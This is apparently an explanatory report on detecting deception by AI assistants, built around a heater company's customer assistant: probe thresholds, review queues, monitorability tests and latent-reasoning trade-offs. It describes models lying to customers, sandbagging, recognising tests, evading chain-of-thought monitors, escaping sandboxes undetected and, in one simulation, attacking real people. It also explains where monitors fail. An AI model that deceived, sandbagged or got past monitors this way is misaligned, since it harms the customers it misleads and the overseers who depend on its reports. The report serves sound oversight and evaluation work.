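Lowering a threshold catches more lies and raises more false alarms. One way to choose a threshold is to compare the cost of a review with the harm it might prevent. Suppose a five-minute review costs the heater company $4, and a false assurance about an overheating heater causes $2,000 of harm on average. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of a lie is above 0.2%. By this calculation, even flags with a precision of 0.9% are worth reviewing if the company has enough reviewers. If the suspected lie concerns a $40 refund, the chance has to exceed 10%.

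The company has to estimate this chance from past reviews, by checking how often flags with a similar probe score turned out to be right, because it can't use the raw score itself. It has to repeat this check whenever the assistant or its customers change.

Kramár and colleagues instead set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false alarm rate on harmless security questions. They were willing to flag some legitimate security work but wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user.

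These weights apply to rates, so they can be misleading when deception is rare. In the supplier's example, there are only 100 lies, so one missed lie adds a percentage point to the miss rate, while one false alarm adds about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point to the false alarm rate. Even with a weight of ten on false alarms, the supplier would accept 1,000 false alarms to catch one more lie. A company that copies published weights should convert them into numbers of cases before it hires reviewers.

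### Blocking an answer or reviewing it afterwards

A flag can stop an action or start a review. UK AISI counts both as uses of monitoring, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. The choice should depend on whether the company can still undo the harm when a reviewer reaches the case. Staff can correct a wrong delivery date the next day, but a customer who hears that a faulty heater is safe may switch it on that evening.

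Blocking has to be fast, and having a language model check each finished reply before the customer sees it adds cost and delay. A probe adds far less of both. Running Alfano and colleagues' probe on a separate graphics processor reduced the number of words Beam could produce per second by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. A probe can also raise an alarm partway through a reply. If the model refuses a harmful request, the probe's score should fall again so that the refusal can go through.

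When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, they estimated that blocking every attack the probe flagged by the end of the reply would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Attackers who know about the probe would probably succeed more often than this, since people had designed the recorded attacks to get past Beam's existing defences.

Blocking also tells the system that something was wrong with its answer. If the software lets the assistant rewrite a blocked reply until one passes, a monitor that catches 95% of lies has about a 40% chance of letting through at least one of ten attempts, assuming independent errors. The heater company should therefore hand the conversation to staff after the first blocked safety answer. It might set response times like these:

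| What the monitor finds | What happens to the reply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The opened report lists a fault that the reply doesn't disclose | The software holds it and staff answer the customer | 10 minutes |
| A safety answer without a lookup | The software holds it and opens the report | A few seconds |
| The probe suspects a lie about safety, but the files support the answer | It goes out and staff review it | The same day |
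| A suspected lie about a refund | It goes out and staff review it if the score is high | One week |

A deadline for reviewers covers only part of the delay. In AISI's July incident, nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed the problem. The company should measure the time from the false answer until the customer receives the correction, including any wait before the monitor runs.

### Single events and patterns over time

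A false positive rate is only meaningful with a unit, such as per action or per task. If an agent takes 50 actions in a task and a monitor checks each one separately, wrongly flagging 1% of them, about 40% of honest tasks will contain at least one false alarm. Scoring whole conversations avoids this problem but makes it harder to see what caused a flag. Alfano and colleagues train and test their probe on passages that each contain one request, action or explanation, but set its threshold by the share of whole harmless conversations it flags. This shows reviewers where to look and keeps the number of alarms predictable.

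Several weak flags can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the heater company's monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, and 200 owners of the same batch contact the assistant. If the assistant is honest with all of them, the monitor should raise about two flags. Eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such groups, so the company could then investigate the batch even if no single flag was convincing. If the assistant lied to a tenth of these owners, a monitor that catches 95% of lies would raise about 21 flags.

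This calculation assumes that the false alarms are unrelated, but one stock phrase that wrongly triggers the monitor could produce eight flags in a morning. Some customers will also receive false answers while the company waits for a pattern, so it should also block clear contradictions.

Language-model monitors may be better suited to measuring how common misbehaviour is than to catching every case. Hall and Thompson (2026) concluded this in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* after testing models on agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, and catching more meant sorting through more false alarms.

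When deception is very rare, even estimates of its overall rate become unreliable. The supplier's monitor flags 1.0094% of all conversations. If the supplier knows the false positive rate is exactly 1%, it can work out that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. If it believes the false positive rate is 0.99%, it will estimate twice as many.

### What large-scale review costs

People can't read every transcript, even when an investigation is important enough to justify it. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate could wrongly flag nearly five million of them for people to check.

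METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much smaller, but it used roughly $300 in computing credits per transcript. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators also had to ask OpenAI to raise their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A customer conversation is far shorter and would cost much less to check. Still, a company planning for an emergency should arrange in advance for enough computing capacity to search its records.

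Most of these figures come from tests or post-incident investigations. They give the heater company a rough idea of costs, but it can't use them to predict how many flags its own customers will generate. The company can find out by running the monitor silently for a few weeks and counting the flags before it promises anyone a response time.

### Signs that the alarms have stopped working

A growing queue is the easiest failure to see. If the supplier receives about 2,100 flags a day and its staff can review 1,000, it will have a backlog of about 7,700 after a week, and a new flag will wait more than seven days if staff review flags in the order they arrive. Reviewing the most serious flags first protects urgent cases, but staff may never reach the rest. The supplier should then raise the threshold for flagging or review a random sample of the minor flags, and record which flags nobody reviewed.

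A short queue can be just as worrying as a long one, because reviewers may be dismissing flags without reading them. If 99% of flags are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one will be right 99% of the time. The number of cases closed is therefore a poor measure of review quality, and the company should also look at how long reviewers spend on each case and whether they open the underlying record.

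A change in the flag rate after a model update is another warning. With about 10,000 flags a day, chance should rarely move the total by more than 300. A fall to 6,000 might mean that the new assistant is more honest, but it might equally mean that the assistant writes less reasoning or that the probe no longer fits its activations. Engineers can check whether the monitor still flags the staged lies they run through each new version to tell these explanations apart.

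A steady flag rate is also weak evidence that deception hasn't increased. If the number of deceptive conversations doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the monitor would raise only 95 more flags, which is within the normal daily variation. The company would notice the change sooner by tracking the cases that reviewers confirm.

Updating the monitor to a newer model can also cause problems. Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the transcripts when given the prompt that METR had used for earlier models. If software records a refusal as "no flag", every conversation the monitor refuses to label will appear clean. The software should treat a refusal, a timeout or an unreadable answer as a failed check and send the case to another monitor.

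A long period without a confirmed case is the hardest sign to interpret. The assistant may have been honest, the monitor may have missed its lies, or reviewers may have dismissed the flags. Suppose the heater assistant misleads two customers a month on average, and the monitor and reviewers together catch half of these cases. Three months would then pass without a confirmed case only about 5% of the time. If they caught one case in twenty, three months without a confirmed case would be quite likely.

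The company can plant a known number of false answers among the real conversations and count how many reach a reviewer who recognises them. When lies are rare, it can learn more this way than by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the supplier's example, the monitor misses five lies a day among almost 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of containing one.

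## Testing whether deception would be noticed

The heater company can plant false answers to test whether a known lie reaches a reviewer who recognises it. But staff wrote those lies, and the assistant's own lies may look different. To learn whether a monitor would detect the assistant's lies, testers have to put it in situations where it might deceive and compare the monitor's output with what the assistant did.

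*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, introduced 13 tests in which a monitor has to predict some property of a model's behaviour. The property can be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The tests use 24 simulated settings, and other researchers have since reused many of them.

### Three kinds of test

An intervention test changes one thing in the model's situation and checks whether the monitor can find out why the behaviour changed. The experiments that planted hints in multiple-choice questions were intervention tests. For the heater assistant, testers would ask the same customer question with and without the instruction to keep refunds low.

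A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. The model doesn't have to misbehave, so the test also works on an honest assistant. For example, the heater company could ask a question that the assistant can answer only by finding the batch number on a receipt and then opening the quality report for that batch. The monitor should be able to name both steps.

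An outcome-property test concerns a feature of the result that testers can measure separately. For example, OpenAI gives models coding tasks that they can't complete honestly, determines which attempts involved cheating, and checks whether a monitor can identify those attempts from the model's reasoning or actions. The heater company could use the quality report to determine whether a reply left out a known fault, then ask a monitor that hasn't seen the reply to predict this from the reasoning.

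### How the score works

OpenAI multiplies the true positive rate, which is the same as recall, by the true negative rate, the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 90% of the lies and clears 80% of the honest answers scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by giving the same verdict every time. If it flags everything, its true negative rate is zero, and so is its score. Tossing a coin for each case would score 0.25.

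OpenAI calls this measure g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. Some papers report the geometric mean itself, which would be 0.85 here instead of 0.72, so a buyer comparing two published scores needs to know which measure each paper used.

The score treats the two rates alike, which doesn't suit a company where deception is rare. A monitor that catches 80% of lies and clears 90% of honest answers also scores 0.72. At a million honest conversations a day, it would raise 100,000 false alarms, while the monitor that clears 80% would raise 200,000. A pass mark should therefore include a separate limit for each rate.

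A score also depends on which monitor the testers used. Xiong and colleagues describe monitorability as a property of the model under test, but they had to measure it with a particular monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and repeated part of the analysis with another. OpenAI calls monitorability two-sided, which fits the score better because it depends on both the model and the monitor.

Bakker and Anwar list three possible causes of a low score: the reasoning leaves out the information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the reasoning is clear and the monitor still gets it wrong. Testers can check for the third by giving the same reasoning to a stronger monitor or a person.

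Reasoning can get a perfect score without being complete. Guan and colleagues describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation. Similarly, the heater assistant doesn't need to explain what a thermostat is, but its reasoning should mention the refund target if the target changed its answer.

#### Removing effects that are only chance

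Intervention tests are prone to a statistical error that can make a model look as though it is hiding something. Suppose testers put one customer question to the assistant 30 times with the refund target and 30 times without it, the number of runs OpenAI uses. The assistant denies the fault in 40% of the runs with the target and 10% of those without it. The target then accounts for about three-quarters of the denials in the runs that include it (30 of the 40 percentage points), and the rest would probably have occurred anyway. The monitor therefore can't be expected to identify the target as the cause of every denial.

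OpenAI originally kept every question where the measured effect was above zero. But even if the refund target had no influence, chance would produce a positive difference on roughly half the questions, and the monitor would score lower for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

Guan and colleagues fixed this by splitting the runs. They use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether to keep a question and the other 12 to calculate the score. They keep the question if the effect in the first group is more than 1.96 times its standard error:

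standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/18 + p₀(1 − p₀)/18]

Here p₁ is the share of denials with the refund target and p₀ the share without it. With 8 denials out of 18 against 1 out of 18, the effect of 0.39 is above the threshold of 0.25, so the question is kept. With 4 denials against 2, the effect of 0.11 is below the threshold of 0.24, so the question is dropped. The score has to come from separate runs because questions that pass often do so partly by chance in the first group of runs.

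This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In the original paper, the score on a sandbagging test seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run, as if the model had learned to conceal its sandbagging. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified from about step 600 onwards to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor had been checking ordinary wrong answers for signs of it.

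### What OpenAI found in 2025

OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A small model given more time to reason could often match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, but this required more computing power.

OpenAI's models scored very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect when a model answers to please the user. This weakness matters a good deal to the heater company. A monitor could be good at catching an assistant that cheats on a programming task and still miss one that reassures customers because they hope for good news.

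More capable monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that reasoned for longer. The extra reasoning helped most when the monitor could read the other model's chain of thought.

OpenAI also tested follow-up questions. After a model had answered, the testers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?", with its earlier reasoning and answer left in place. The model reasoned again before replying, which gave the monitor more text. This improved detection on average across four OpenAI models, especially where the original reasoning was short, and asking several times improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning, so the new reasoning contained more evidence than the replies did.

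The method adds little overhead because the company needs it only for conversations it already suspects. The results are preliminary, though, and come from models that wrote down more of their reasoning than some newer models do.

### What the monitor should see

The heater company's monitor can read the stored actions, the written reasoning or both. A single score for a monitor that reads both can't show how well it would work with only one. Suppose the company tests 100 lies. The monitor catches 60 of them from actions alone, 80 from reasoning alone and 90 from both. If the next version of the assistant stops writing its reasoning, recall will drop from 90% to 60%. If another company's monitor catches 88 from actions alone and 90 from both, the same change would lower its recall by only two percentage points.

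Showing a monitor the AI's reasoning as well as its actions can also make the monitor miss more bad behavior. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research into this problem, which is most serious where the reasoning is the main clue. FAR.AI's experiment with a persuasive written excuse was an example. The heater company can check for this by comparing the monitor's recall on actions alone with its recall on actions and reasoning together.

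### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports on all three arrangements. It covers ordinary tests and tests in which OpenAI gave the model a reason to avoid detection.

| What the monitor reads | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Recall fell compared with earlier models. Astra sometimes evaded the monitor when it knew the monitor was there |
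| Actions only | Detection was better than for earlier models |
| Both | The monitor remained effective in most tests, but Astra evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tasks |

In ordinary tests, most of the decline came from Astra writing less. When Astra reasoned at length, its reasoning usually still gave the monitor enough information. The decline was uneven, and on some tests Astra scored almost perfectly or about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

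The change in Astra's control over its reasoning was larger. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about what to write there in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. But Astra couldn't make itself easier to monitor when OpenAI told it to.

In the test with the most reassuring result, OpenAI gave Astra a main task along with hidden mathematics problems that it couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. A monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics always found them. OpenAI infers that Astra can't disguise complicated reasoning as ordinary text, so the risk may be largely confined to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

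That inference goes further than the evidence. A written plan can be essential to a task without being incriminating. An assistant that had to mislead a safety regulator for months would need notes on dates, batch numbers and earlier letters, but so would an honest one. The mathematics test was also easy for the monitor because its target was specified in advance. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures of this general kind in models of up to 31 billion parameters, though only for harmless behaviours. The paper also reports a flaw in its scoring method, which could give full marks to a model that named every possible influence in its reasoning.

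#### The disagreement about the cause

OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence, not to the new architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Critics accept that intelligence is part of the cause but doubt that it explains everything, because the drop was larger than they expected from the trend in earlier models.

They also note that the largest falls were in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a reader could hold the reasoning against the model. A general gain in silent reasoning should have affected harmless tasks as well. This pattern is suggestive, but the tests with the largest falls may simply need less writing. Another possible cause is the training data, which may now contain many descriptions of companies reading their models' reasoning. The experiment by Haskins and colleagues makes this plausible, because documents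 about a monitor were enough to change a model's reasoning.

The critics' explanation is in some ways more hopeful, because OpenAI could change its data or its design. If OpenAI is right, every more intelligent model will be harder to monitor even if developers make no mistakes. The company warns that a few more declines of this size would leave it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

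Astra isn't the only such model. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models" to monitor, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). It adds that Argon's reasoning remains legible and informative, with no spontaneous attempts to obscure it.

### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

Developers test their own models with their own methods, which makes it hard to compare companies. On 2 December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI published a study of models from several developers. They examined how much the models can do without written reasoning, how well the models control what they write, and how often they get past a monitor that reads only actions.

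The researchers measured silent reasoning with mathematics problems and rated their difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing out any working. No model tested earlier had solved problems rated above about six minutes.

Both times are estimates, and the figure for Astra may be too high. In its assessment for Astra's system card, AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that writes no reasoning, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement. Even if the figure is right, it applies only to mathematics, and nobody has shown that a model able to solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning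 can also plan an equally demanding deception that way.

The researchers tested how well models can control their reasoning by telling them to leave particular content out of it. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The study shows what models can do on request, but does not estimate how often they do it in real use. Better control also does not always go with worse monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and on the monitorability test.

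To test action monitors, the researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach and do. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The rate was 32% for a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it hasn't named, and below 15% for the earlier models.

The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across the tests. If it refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The figure therefore reflects the monitor's weakness against a model that is trying to escape, and is little evidence of how often the released model would try.

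The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. This fits OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions are easier to monitor than its reasoning, since a long series of unusual commands is hard to hide. The heater assistant's lie requires only one short message, so the company can't count on the same advantage and has to compare that message with the quality report.

### Deciding which answers are lies

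To calculate a detector's recall, researchers have to decide which answers in the test are lies. In a 2025 paper on deception detectors, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to evaluate a detector. They also question whether current models have definite beliefs.

Wrong labels can make a lie detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose testers label 200 false answers as lies, but in 20 of them the assistant had misread the batch number. A perfect lie detector would flag only the 180 real lies, so the testers would record its recall as 90%. A monitor that flagged every false answer would get 100%, although it couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

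A model's direct answers can conflict with its reasoning, so asking it what it believed doesn't settle whether it caused harm knowingly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the July 2026 situation in which AISI's agents acted against real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Researchers would therefore label the same attack an honest mistake if they relied on the model's reasoning, but knowing harm if they relied on its direct answer.

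The heater company can avoid much of this difficulty by labelling something it can check. Two members of staff, working separately, compare each reply with the quality report and mark whether the reply left the customer unaware of a recorded fault. How often they disagree gives a rough idea of how reliable the labels are. The company can determine whether the refund target caused the omissions only for groups of runs, by comparing omission rates with and without the target. The monitor's pass mark should depend on the staff's labels, because the customer is in danger whatever caused the omission.

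### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with customers. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Mythos 5.2 may not have believed it was being tested, or acted on that suspicion, every time it considered the possibility, so explicit suspicion of this kind could have affected at most 96% of runs.

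The damage could still be serious. Suppose the heater assistant misleads 10% of customers but is honest whenever it suspects a test, which it does in 96% of test conversations. In 1,000 test conversations, it would behave normally in only 40 and mislead the customer in about four of those. The company would measure a rate of 0.4%, underestimating the true rate by a factor of 25.

The bias can also go the other way, because a model that thinks the people in a test are imaginary may be more willing to harm them, as Mythos 5's reasoning suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model. This makes sense because the model's judgment about what is real can be wrong, as it was in July. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model recognised the test.

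The heater company has real conversations to test with, which is an advantage over laboratories that build artificial scenarios. It can copy last month's customer messages, remove personal details and change only the batch number and the quality report. It should then run a second version that openly announces a test. If the assistant lies less or writes shorter reasoning in that version, it is reacting to being tested, and the company should be more cautious about good results from the first version. If nothing changes, this is only mildly reassuring, because the assistant may have recognised both versions as tests.

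### Tests that the model fails on purpose

Sandbagging undermines tests of ability in the same way, and testers usually can't tell which low scores are deliberate.

An auditing game is one way to deal with the missing labels. One team prepares a set of models, some of which deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", and another team has to work out which ones do. The organisers know which models are sandbagging, so they can count the mistakes. UK AISI published a game like this in December 2025 that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. These games can show that a method fails, but they are weaker evidence that it works, because a model that learned to sandbag by itself might do so differently from one that researchers had prepared.

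In AISI's related work, activation probes for deception did well at first, while a monitor that read only text got worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

After testing Astra for sandbagging, OpenAI conceded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model sandbagging covertly. That conclusion applies to monitors that read the model's text. Testers can still look for inconsistent scores on matched tasks. If the heater assistant finds 90 of 100 defect reports in copied customer conversations but only 70 of 100 in matched items from an official test, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A broken tool or an unfamiliar format could still be the cause.

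### A test plan for the heater assistant

The heater company wants to claim that its monitor catches at least a certain share of the replies that conceal a recorded fault. Catching all 20 such replies in a test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a monitor with a recall of only 87% would do this about 6% of the time. The table gives the number of cases the company needs to support a claim with 95% confidence, assuming that the cases are independent.

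| Claimed recall | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with up to five misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 103 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 208 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 1,049 |

If the true recall is r, the chance of catching all n cases is rⁿ. The middle column gives the smallest n that brings this chance below 5%. For a recall of 95%, n is 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

The smaller tests take less work, but good monitors often fail them. A monitor with a true recall of 98% would catch all 59 cases only about 30% of the time, but it would have a 76% chance of passing the test with 208 cases and five permitted misses. The company has to choose the number of cases and permitted misses in advance, because adding cases until the monitor passes would make the confidence level meaningless.

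A total can also hide a serious weakness. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. The heater company should therefore set a pass mark for each source of test cases:

| Test cases | Number | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| False denials that the assistant produces itself under the refund target | 103 | At most 5 missed |
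| False denials written by staff | 103 | At most 5 missed |
| True but misleading replies | 103 | At most 5 missed |
| False denials by a copy of the assistant trained to conceal faults | 103 | At most 5 missed |
| Honest replies, including some to angry customers and some that grant refunds | 1,049 | At most 5 flagged |

Each of the first four results supports a recall of at least 90% for that group, and the last supports a false positive rate of no more than 1%. A monitor with a true recall of 98% in every group has roughly a 93% chance of passing all four recall tests, but at 95% the chance falls to about 12%, so the engineers need to aim for a recall well above 90%.

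The first group may take many conversations to collect. If the assistant conceals the fault in one conversation out of 50, the company needs about 5,150 to get 103 cases. Staff should compare every reply in the sample with the quality report. Searching by hand for obvious lies would be quicker, and UK AISI used hand-picked examples to estimate how much cheating its own monitor missed, but people tend to find the cases that are easy to see, which makes a monitor look better than it is. If the assistant never conceals the fault, the company can't measure recall on its natural lies and has to use process tests to check that the monitor can still follow the assistant's reasoning.

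The cases must also differ from one another. If staff write 20 conversations and make five slightly reworded copies of each, the monitor may miss all five copies for the same reason. A standard correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of copies and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With five copies and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 103 cases are worth only about 34. Staff should write different conversations, and the engineers who build the monitor should never see them.

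The monitor should have to pass using only the opened files and the reply, because the assistant might stop writing its reasoning after an update. The company should also run the same cases with the reasoning alone and with the reasoning, files and reply together, and keep the results. If the share of the 412 concealed faults that the monitor caught from reasoning alone fell by ten percentage points, the drop would be much larger than chance could easily explain. It would be a sign that the reasoning was becoming less informative, even if the monitor still passed.

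Good recall doesn't help with conversations the monitor never receives. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes separate claims about whether monitors cover every place where a developer uses its agents, whether they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. If the heater company's monitor catches 90% of concealed faults in the conversations it reads, but reads only 80% of conversations because the telephone service runs on different software, it catches 72% overall. To check whether it can trust the monitor, the company can run the same cases through a model from another supplier and have staff examine every disagreement.

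The company should repeat the plan with fresh cases whenever it changes the assistant, the monitor or the instructions. Until a new version passes, staff should answer questions about the faulty batch themselves.

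## Weighing transparency against speed, cost, privacy and secrecy

Some monitoring takes away the reason people use a system. A heater company can have staff answer every question about a faulty batch while it tests its assistant, but it would have little use for the assistant if staff did this all year. A live interpreting service is useless if someone has to approve each sentence before the listener hears it, and an employee who wants to report fraud won't describe it to an assistant whose transcripts go to the managers involved.

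A company can often move the monitoring instead of dropping it, for example by checking the interpreting after the meeting or having an outside firm read the fraud reports. The heater company's problem is easier because its most important check only compares the file the system opened with its reply. This costs almost nothing and delays only answers about safety. The conflicts are harder to resolve when the evidence is in the system's written reasoning, because that reasoning takes time and money to produce, suppliers may keep it secret, and it repeats what customers said in confidence.

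### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of a task in its activations and write down less of its reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI tested whether a developer could avoid this by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. The researchers pretrained models with amounts of compute that differed by up to a factor of a hundred, then used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of equally capable models.

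A smaller model at higher reasoning effort could replace a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. With that same computing power, the larger model could have reasoned for longer and been slightly more capable, but it would have been harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the lost capability. Its announcement describes the trade as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability" and gives no single figure for the tax.

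The evidence for a small tax is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the loss could be larger on unfamiliar work. The comparison also left out waiting time, which customers notice more than computing power. Raschka's comparison of two OpenAI products gives a rough idea of how much more a small model writes. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, although each of Luna's tokens should take less computation.

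Suppose switching to a smaller model would add three cents to each of the heater company's 6,000 safety conversations a month, or $180. If a false assurance causes $2,000 of harm on average, the switch pays for itself if it helps the monitor catch one more lie every eleven months. But the company's main check doesn't read the reasoning, so the switch might not help catch any more lies. The company would probably do better to keep the faster model and spend the money on asking it follow-up questions at a high reasoning effort in flagged cases. OpenAI thinks this could help even where the model originally wrote no reasoning, if developers train models to expect a change of effort partway through a conversation.

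### What developers gain from latent reasoning

The main argument for giving up readable reasoning text is speed. A model that writes out its reasoning has to produce the tokens one after another. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes a model called LOTUS that instead sets aside a block of positions for each expected reasoning step. It passes all the blocks through its layers together, several times, and writes out only the answer.

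On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model using LOTUS, a latent reasoning method, scored within one point of a model that wrote out its steps. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast as writing the steps as compact equations and 6.9 times as fast as writing them in ordinary sentences. Earlier latent methods had fallen further behind written reasoning as models grew beyond 1 billion parameters, which was a reason to expect developers to keep the text. LOTUS weakens that reason, though leading models are far larger and do much harder work.

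Speeding up reasoning doesn't speed up the whole system by the same amount. Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and Grillo (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, tested another looped method on two sets of programming problems. The method was about as accurate as written reasoning and cut reasoning time by a factor of about 42, but the system's total throughput rose by only 9.2%. If reasoning takes two of the ten seconds that a heater customer waits, the same 42-fold gain would cut the wait to about eight seconds. An agent that reasons for an hour between actions would gain far more, but overseers also most need to read the written plans of such an agent.

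Kahn reports that studies have found looped models, which run the same layers more than once, matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Developers who don't loop their models probably give up less than that, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, as Raschka explains. Looping instead saves memory, because the model has fewer weights to store. Developers can also loop a model that still writes its reasoning.

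*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, makes a fairer comparison by giving looped and ordinary models nearly the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. Looping then reduced the computation needed for training by 6.8% to 18.0%, in models of up to 54 billion parameters. The design runs the middle half of the layers twice and the rest once, so information passes through 1.5 times as many layers as it would without the loop. A developer could therefore get this saving with far less depth than a model that reasons entirely in activations.

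It is harder to say how much looping reduces readability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that few of the looped models researchers can download reason well enough to study.

Latent reasoning may be partly readable. When Fan and colleagues converted LOTUS's finished blocks into words, they recovered most of the expected steps, along with some valid alternatives absent from the training data. However, they had trained each block to match a known correct step. The model also computes its answer from the activations, which can hold more than the recovered words. In a heater assistant built this way, a block that translates as "check batch 417" might also carry the refund target.

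#### A more honest model that is harder to read

Buyers usually can't choose a model's speed and the readability of its reasoning separately. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI doesn't attribute the gain to recurrent depth, and Raschka expects better training and data to explain most of Astra's success. Whatever the cause, customers who choose Astra for its speed also get less informative reasoning than Sol's.

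The newer model may also misbehave less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of lies that nobody notices depends on both how often a model lies and how many of its lies the monitor misses:

undetected lies = number of lies × (1 − recall)

If the heater company's old model lies in 20 of 10,000 conversations and the monitor catches 90% of those lies, it misses two. It would also miss two if a new model lied in only 10 conversations and it caught 80% of them, so the company could accept catching a somewhat smaller share of lies in exchange for a model that lies less often.

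This calculation fails if the company can't measure how often the new model lies. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum essay from September 2026, argues that OpenAI relied on Astra's chain of thought for important evidence of its good behaviour, although the chain of thought had become less informative. The heater company can avoid this problem by counting lies by comparison with the quality report, which works equally well for both models.

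### Why suppliers hide the reasoning

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says the main reason is to protect the reasoning from supervision pressure. If customers could read the reasoning, the company would have a motive to train the model to make it look good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning for the same reason.

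Unsafe content is also a reason to keep the chain of thought hidden. OpenAI wants the model to reason in private, without being punished for what it writes there. A model trained this way may work through dangerous details that it then leaves out of its answer. Publishing the raw text would expose those details, unless the company trained the model not to write them.

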